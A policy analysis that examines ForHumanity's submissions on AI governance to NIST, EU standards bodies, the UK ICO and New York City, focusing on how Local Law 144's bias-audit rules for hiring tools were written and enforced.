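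ForHumanity wanted trained ethics experts to take over choices that developers were making without training and sometimes without realizing it. These included whether a system is necessary at all and how to design interfaces for children, a subject that British and Californian rules then covered. In its final framework, NIST instead recommends diverse teams that resolve conflicts between values openly and justify how they do so. ForHumanity is right that developers often make these choices without noticing them. It is less clear that an ethics officer would choose better, because the profession has no agreed qualification and ForHumanity itself offers training in the subject. An ethics officer is probably most useful for spotting these choices and making sure somebody records them.

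ForHumanity also said that NIST had omitted an adverse incident reporting system and a tool for whistle-blowers. The draft mentioned identifying and responding to incidents, but gave the public no clear way to report them. In the final version, NIST added two relevant outcomes: companies should tell affected communities about incidents and errors, and users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal against results. ForHumanity can't take sole credit for these, because ITI had been asking for a separate "Respond" function since the concept paper.

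Incident reports matter to the argument about disclosure, though ForHumanity didn't explicitly connect the two. The FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after it approves a drug, because trials are too small to reveal the rare ones, and manufacturers then update the labels. A company that doesn't collect reports about its AI system can disclose only the risks it knew about at release.

ForHumanity's last argument to NIST concerned innovation. It said that risk management should affect only the denominator in the ratio of reward to risk, so that every unit of risk removed makes each unit of reward more valuable. If a system has a reward of 100 and a risk of 20, the ratio is 5, and halving the risk raises it to 10. But safeguards often reduce the reward too. If halving the risk also meant switching off the system's most useful feature and cutting the reward to 40, the ratio would fall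 to 4. Carrier and colleagues had been more careful in 2021, when they described "tensions and tradeoffs" between protecting people from AI and letting them benefit from it. The ratio also doesn't show that the reward and the risk may fall to different people. An employer gets most of the reward from a hiring tool, for example, while applicants bear much of the risk.

### Who should write the standards

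In the same 2021 filing, Carrier and colleagues explained why ForHumanity writes its own rules instead of relying on bodies such as ISO and its European and British counterparts. They said these bodies depend on industry funding, neglect some subjects and reach consensus too slowly on others, and that only ForHumanity always aims for pass-or-fail audit criteria. In their view, none of the AI standards these bodies had published was relevant to ForHumanity's certification schemes. ForHumanity would adopt the bodies' basic terminology, review their guidance and consider using future standards, but would "not automatically weaken or lower standards" because other countries disagreed.

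The worry about industry is reasonable. Writing standards takes years of meetings, and large companies can pay staff to attend them. ISO's idea of consensus requires the absence of sustained opposition from any important interest, though not unanimity, so a determined industry group can delay or dilute a rule. Others have raised similar concerns. According to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission met a complainant's representatives in January 2025 to discuss transparency in European AI standardisation and the mix of experts on the responsible committee.

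ITI made the opposing case to NIST, arguing that shared international terms and requirements prevent duplicated work and conflicting interpretations, and make it easier for companies to fit AI into their existing risk management. ForHumanity used nearly the same argument when it asked NIST to adopt the ISO 31000 vocabulary. That vocabulary is widespread because many countries agreed on it, through the kind of process that ForHumanity finds too slow.

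Consensus bodies also have better checks on their power. The public can usually comment on a draft before national members vote on it. At ForHumanity, a company or union that objects can comment but cannot vote.

Ordinary standards also differ less from pass-or-fail rules than Carrier and colleagues suggested. Auditors have certified companies against ISO's information security standard for years, and in December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable standard for managing AI. Both standards set requirements that a company can fail to meet. They do leave more to judgement than ForHumanity would like, and a company can often keep its certificate while it corrects a minor failure. ForHumanity's rules may therefore be stricter, but they have little effect if companies can ignore them. The consensus bodies could sensibly set the common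 requirements, and groups like ForHumanity could turn them into detailed tests. Carrier and colleagues expected something like this, predicting that ForHumanity would concentrate on certification and professional skills as the two sides converged.

### The EU: a seat on the standards committee

Standards carry more weight in Europe than in the United States. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law once the EU has cited that standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, draft these standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. ForHumanity's criteria can't create this presumption however strict they are, so ForHumanity has good reason to influence the committee.

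In his 2021 letter to NIST, Carrier named the EU among the bodies that ForHumanity had helped, without saying how. A year later ForHumanity described itself as "under contract as a technical liaison" to JTC 21, and said it had written a full set of audit criteria for the proposed Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) lists ForHumanity among the non-profits at the committee's November 2025 plenary meeting in Copenhagen, which had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. Attendance is weak evidence of influence, because liaison organisations in the European system can comment and propose text, but the national standards bodies vote.

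The committee has tried to broaden its membership. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a task group that brings new groups into the discussions, and in 2026 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) agreed to contribute its research and expertise to JTC 21. This partly answers ForHumanity's complaint about industry dominance, but its complaint about speed has held up better. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures" to finish the main standards sooner.

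The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. The late standards were a main reason for the delay. As a result, no company yet had to meet the requirements in late 2026, four years after ForHumanity had written audit criteria for them.

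When the duties begin, they will include less of ForHumanity's programme than it might have hoped in 2022. The final Act still requires companies to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, but lawmakers removed the sentence about communicating that risk to the user. Suppliers must instead give organisations that use a high-risk system instructions covering the known and foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. An employer must tell job applicants that it is using such a system on them, but need not list the remaining risks. The Act also does not require an outside audit of most systems in the first group. The supplier of a hiring tool can check its own compliance, using the harmonised standards if it wishes. Independent certification is compulsory mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside checks.

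### The UK: a certification scheme without approval

ForHumanity's main British submission was a certification scheme it had sent to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) by September 2021. The scheme covers compliance with the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law, and applies to any system that handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. Certification under this law is voluntary, but it must be based on criteria the ICO has approved.

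The ICO had not approved the scheme by April 2024, and there is no sign that it has since. ForHumanity's web page for the scheme, *UK GDPR*, lists it as "in progress" at version 2.6. The *A-H* section of the ICO's public register listed three schemes in July 2026, none of them ForHumanity's. In April 2024, the *I-O* section listed one scheme, for legal services, and the *P-Z* section listed one for training providers.

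The approved schemes are all narrower than ForHumanity's, covering matters such as age checks and the disposal of old computer equipment. The ICO's *Certification schemes* says that criteria may cover a specific issue or be more general, so breadth is not a formal obstacle. The ICO has given no public reason for the long wait. The lack of approval conflicts with how ForHumanity has described its work. Carrier and colleagues told NIST in 2021 that ForHumanity was training people on "all of our government approved audit criteria", but named no criteria that a government had approved. Their main example of the approval process was the British scheme, which had only been submitted.

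Even if the scheme were approved, a company could submit only its safest system for audit and let customers assume that the certificate covers the rest. The company chooses which systems the auditor examines, and ForHumanity leaves it responsible for having all the necessary ones audited. The contract must state exactly where each audited system begins and ends, which helps a careful reader of the certificate.

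The scheme is very strict about control over personal data. An operator must be able to stop a system from processing personal data and make it delete the data on request, and an auditor can't certify a system whose autonomy prevents this. The rule is easy to apply to a customer database but much harder to apply to a large language model, because the developer usually can't remove one person's data from the trained model without retraining it. If an auditor read the rule as covering data that a model has absorbed in training, many of today's most widely used AI systems would fail.

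## Who may audit and which tools are covered: the New York City hearing

Of the governments Carrier addressed, only New York City was writing rules for a law that already required outside auditors. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers to screen people for a job or promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

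The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which had to fill in the details, proposed rules in September 2022, revised them in December and held a hearing on the revision on 23 January 2023. Carrier testified there for ForHumanity, which sent a letter in his name the same day. The department's page for the first round, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), shows 20 online comments, none from ForHumanity, and no October 2022 text by ForHumanity has turned up elsewhere.

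### What the bias audit measures

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool advances 160 men (40%) and 90 women (30%). The women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If the tool scores people instead of choosing them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor also calculates ratios for combined groups, such as Hispanic women.

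American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rough guide under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Fred Oswald of Rice University told the department that selection rates of 1.5% and 2% break the rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while rates of 76% and 95% satisfy it with a gap of 19 percentage points.

Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, found two more weaknesses. The first is that employers rarely hire everyone who scores above the median. If half of the men and half of the women score above it, the ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top tenth might interview 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. The second is that bias can build up over several stages. If a tool and then a human interviewer each have a ratio of 0.81, each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.66.

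The law sets no pass mark. According to the city's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), it requires no particular action in response to the results. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it may then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. In the bias audit, an outsider therefore measures the tool but does not give the verdict that ForHumanity expects from an audit. Carrier still told the hearing that ForHumanity fully supported the law, and neither his testimony nor the letter included a request for a pass mark or certified auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, did ask the city to set professional standards for auditors. Carrier concentrated on who could be an auditor and which tools they would have to examine.

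### Inside or outside the company

The department's first draft required only that the auditor not be involved in using or developing the tool. Hickok (2022), a former human resources practitioner who founded AIethicist.org, pointed out that this would let a vendor or employer have its own staff do the audit. Another commenter noticed that the vendor did the audit in the draft's example. The December draft ruled out anyone who worked for the employer or the vendor, or had a financial stake in either.

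Jason Albert of ADP, a payroll and human resources company that supplies hiring tools, asked the department to return to the first version. He testified that a company's own people often understand its systems best and that the outside audit industry was "still nascent" (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *DCWP Rules Hearing*, 2023). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) made the same request in writing, saying that outside auditors would cost more and that, without universal standards or certification, nobody could be sure their measurements were valid.

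Carrier spoke straight after Albert and disagreed with him. He said the December draft came much closer to real independence but did not "go quite far enough". He called external auditors a "fourth line of defense". The phrase comes from risk management, where the first three lines are usually the managers who run a system, the staff who oversee its risks, and the internal auditors. ADP's proposal would have left the audits to the internal auditors. Hickok, who also testified, congratulated the department on clarifying the independence of auditors.

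An impact ratio requires only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, so an outsider can calculate it as well as an insider if the company provides the data. Albert's point about expertise would be a good one if the auditor had to examine how the software works. The Chamber was right that standards were missing, but employees lacked them too, and their employer would prefer a good result. Cost is the better objection, though the department had already reduced it by letting employers share one audit of a common tool if they contributed their data, a change that Albert praised.

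### What the Sarbanes-Oxley definition would have added

Carrier asked the city to take its definition of independence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). ForHumanity's letter, in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), added the EU's Digital Services Act as a fourth source. ForHumanity wrote that the city's definition was "at odds" with all four, and that departing from tested definitions exposed the law to legal challenge.

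That exaggerates the difference. The SEC asks whether an auditor is capable of exercising "objective and impartial judgment on all issues" in the engagement, and the city's draft used almost the same words. The city also used the SEC's test for financial interests, which excludes any direct interest in the client and any material indirect one. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) thought the phrase about judgment was too weak, and wanted the rule to require auditors to exercise such judgment, not just be capable of it.

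The accounting rules do go further in four ways:

- **Appearances.** The SEC also disqualifies an auditor whom a reasonable investor, knowing the facts, would not consider impartial.
- **Other work.** Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling a client certain services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and management. The city excluded auditors who had helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. A firm could still audit a vendor's hiring tool while running the vendor's internal audit department under a much larger contract.
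- **Time.** The partner in charge of a company's audit must hand over after five years. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. The city's bans on employment and financial interests applied only while the audit was under way, so an employee could leave the vendor on Friday and start auditing a tool they had never worked on the next Monday.
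- **Fees.** The SEC and the PCAOB prohibit fees that depend on the audit's result. The city had no explicit ban.

These would have been improvements, though the vendor or employer would still have chosen and paid the auditor. But ForHumanity asked in its letter for "strict adoptions" of existing definitions, and the city could not have put the accounting rules into law unchanged. They refer to financial statements, investors and audit committees, which have no counterpart in a bias audit, and they rely on the PCAOB to inspect audit firms, whereas New York had no inspector for bias auditors.

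The Digital Services Act, which Carrier left out of his spoken testimony, would have been an easier model because it covers audits of large online platforms. It bars an auditor who has sold the platform related services in the 12 months before the audit, and the auditor must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It also bans fees that depend on the result and prevents an auditor from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The city could have copied those provisions with few changes.

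### A score as one factor among several

The larger dispute was about scope. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. The department narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

A recruiter might have 500 applications and a tool that scores each from 0 to 100. If the recruiter gives equal weight to the score, work experience, education and a cover letter, the tool needs no audit, because the score is not the only factor, doesn't outweigh any of the others and doesn't overrule anything. Yet the score could easily decide who gets an interview, particularly if the recruiter opens the applications in order of score and stops after the first 50. If the software itself rejected everyone below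 a cut-off, the employer would be relying on the score alone at that stage, and the law would apply.

Data & Society pointed out that the test would cover a score with 20% of the weight if eight other factors had 10% each, but might not cover a score with 49% if one other factor had 51%. The New York Civil Liberties Union had said in the first round that an employer could use two automated tools with equal weight and have neither audited. Credo AI said that very few employers measure how much a score contributes to a decision, so most would lack the numbers needed to apply the test.

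The department also defined machine learning and the related terms in the law. Under its December draft, a tool met this definition only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs and their weights, and developers refined the model with cross-validation or with separate training and testing data. A program that only counts how many words a résumé shares with the job advertisement would fall outside the definition, although it could disadvantage people who describe the same skills in different words.

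Carrier objected to both definitions. He told the hearing that terms such as "artificial intelligence" had proved very hard to define, and that ForHumanity had already heard of providers who planned to avoid the law by changing how they described their systems. The letter added that vendors would have a reason to make their tools cruder. Neither named a vendor, so this was a prediction supported by some hearsay. Nathan Mondragon, chief psychologist at the interview software vendor HireVue, offered better support when he said that cross-validation was optional, so a developer could avoid the law by leaving it out. That would make it a bad rule, because it would reward companies for testing their software less.

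Shea Brown endorsed Carrier's comments on scope, and Hickok also wanted both definitions removed. Their support is weaker evidence because they had written a 2021 paper on bias with Carrier, which ForHumanity's letter cites. But others with no evident tie to ForHumanity made similar complaints. They included a law firm that represents workers, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the founder of the vendor Pymetrics, and Selvena Brooks-Powers, a council member who had voted for the law. Some of them overstated the problem. Brooks-Powers, for example, said the draft covered only tools that fully replaced or overruled human decisions, but it also covered tools whose output carried the most weight in a decision.

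Employers wanted a narrow law. ADP welcomed the three-part test in October 2022 because it excluded uses of machine learning that merely supplement a decision. The Chamber wanted to keep only the first part, reliance on the output alone, and to exempt automated résumé searches, which together would have excluded most of the market.

Carrier instead proposed borrowing the definition of an "automated system" from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions". In the letter, he called any departure from this definition a "reckless challenge to Federal level experts". The blueprint was a white paper with no legal force, and its definition was written for a statement of principles rather than a law with fines. Applied literally, the definition could cover a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience,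 while Local Law 144 expressly exempts spreadsheets that don't substantially assist in decisions.

Carrier's wish for "more generic terms" on scope is also in some tension with ForHumanity's objection to vague audit criteria. He could reply that an outside auditor applies the audit criteria, whereas the employer decides whether the law covers its own tool and will use any precise wording to avoid it. But an employer can exploit vague wording too, at least until a regulator or court disagrees.

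The letter proposed a solution that would have avoided both problems. It listed 58 uses of automated tools in 13 categories, taken from a guide by C. L. Miller of the Center for Inclusive Change. An employer using "resume keyword scoring" would know that it needed an audit, whatever weight it gave the score. TruEra, an AI testing company, and Credo AI also suggested giving examples. But most of Miller's categories concern existing employees, and include chair sensors that time their breaks and software that docks their pay. The law covers only screening for hiring and promotion, and the department couldn't extend it by rule. ForHumanity would have had a stronger case if it had submitted only the items on recruitment and promotion.

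### Whether the tools work

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted audits to examine both whether a tool works and whether it is biased. A wider scope would not solve this problem. She had helped test two products that infer an applicant's personality. Crystal frequently produced different profiles from the same résumé depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text, and Humantic AI gave different results for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile.

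A tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would, with enough applicants, select about 50% of every group and have an impact ratio close to 1. It would get an excellent result in a bias audit but be useless, and qualified people would miss out on jobs because of it. In its letter, ForHumanity complained that the city looked only at outcomes, and it asked for checks on the data and the design as well. Those checks might catch some bad tools, but Stoyanovich's request was more direct.

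She also recommended giving applicants two short labels, one before they apply that lists what the tool screens for and one after the decision that shows how they measured up. This would help rejected applicants more than the disclosure ForHumanity had requested from NIST, which was for the system's buyers and users.

### What the city adopted

The department published its final rule in April 2023. CIO Dive reported that comments at the January hearing had led to changes, and that enforcement would begin on 5 July.

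| Request by Carrier or ForHumanity | Final rule |
|---|---|
| Keep the requirement for outside auditors | Kept, despite ADP and the Chamber |
| Use the Sarbanes-Oxley, SEC and PCAOB definition of independence | Not adopted; the December definition stayed |
| Remove the definition of machine learning | Kept, but without the condition about cross-validation and training data |
| Remove the three-part test for "substantially assist" | Kept |
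| Use the White House definition of an automated system | Not adopted |
| List the covered uses | Not adopted |
| Look for bias in data and design as well as outcomes | Not adopted; impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity remain the minimum |

The department made one change of the kind Carrier wanted, but it matches HireVue's criticism more closely than his. Developers can no longer avoid coverage by skipping a testing step, but the program that counts matching words is still not covered, because no computer chooses its inputs or weights. The three-part test mattered more, since it can exempt even a very sophisticated tool, and the department did not change it. On independence, Carrier was defending a rule the department had already written. His testimony may have helped the department resist ADP and the Chamber, but there is no direct evidence of that.

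### How the law has worked

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as an applicant would, for the documents the law requires. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. One of the researchers, Jacob Metcalf, had signed Data & Society's comment warning that the definitions were too narrow, so the researchers were not disinterested observers. But the counts are simple and other people could repeat them.

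Fewer than 5% of the 391 employers had posted an audit. This is consistent with Carrier's warning about scope but does not confirm it, because nobody outside a company knows whether it uses a covered tool. The compliance rate would be 90% if 20 of the employers used one, but only 9% if 200 did. The study's title refers to the fact that a missing audit does not show whether an employer complied. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law essentially leaves companies to decide for themselves whether it applies to them. This supports Carrier's claim that the definitions let employers avoid the law, but does not show how many did.

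Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair by this measure, or the auditors may have been lenient. Employers with worse results may also have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law didn't cover it and published nothing. To find out whether Carrier was right that the city's independence rule was too weak, someone would have to repeat a sample of audits using the original data and compare the results of auditors who had other business with the client with those of auditors who didn't. Neither this study nor the later official review did this.

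The staff of the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, carried out the official review, which covered the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025, and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. The department received only two complaints in those two years. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters of them never reached the department.

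The compliance checks were no better. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the department found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The Comptroller's staff faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, so some of the 17 may not be violations. Even so, the gap suggests that the department missed violations it could have found under its own rule.

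ForHumanity predicted in its letter that the law would "quickly become meaningless" if the city kept narrowing the kinds of bias it looked for. By 2025 the law had certainly achieved little, but some employers it covered were probably ignoring it, and a broader definition would not have changed that. Carrier did not mention enforcement in his testimony or the letter. Brooks-Powers told the department to hire experts who could hold bad actors to account, and Jiahao Chen, who runs an auditing business, had urged the city in October 2022 to invest in its own auditors. ForHumanity also warned in the letter that vendors would make their tools cruder to escape the law. That prediction remains untested because nobody has compared the tools on sale before and after the rule.

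DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. To enforce Local Law 144, inspectors would need to ask employers which tools they use and how recruiters use the scores, since inspectors can't learn either from an employer's website.
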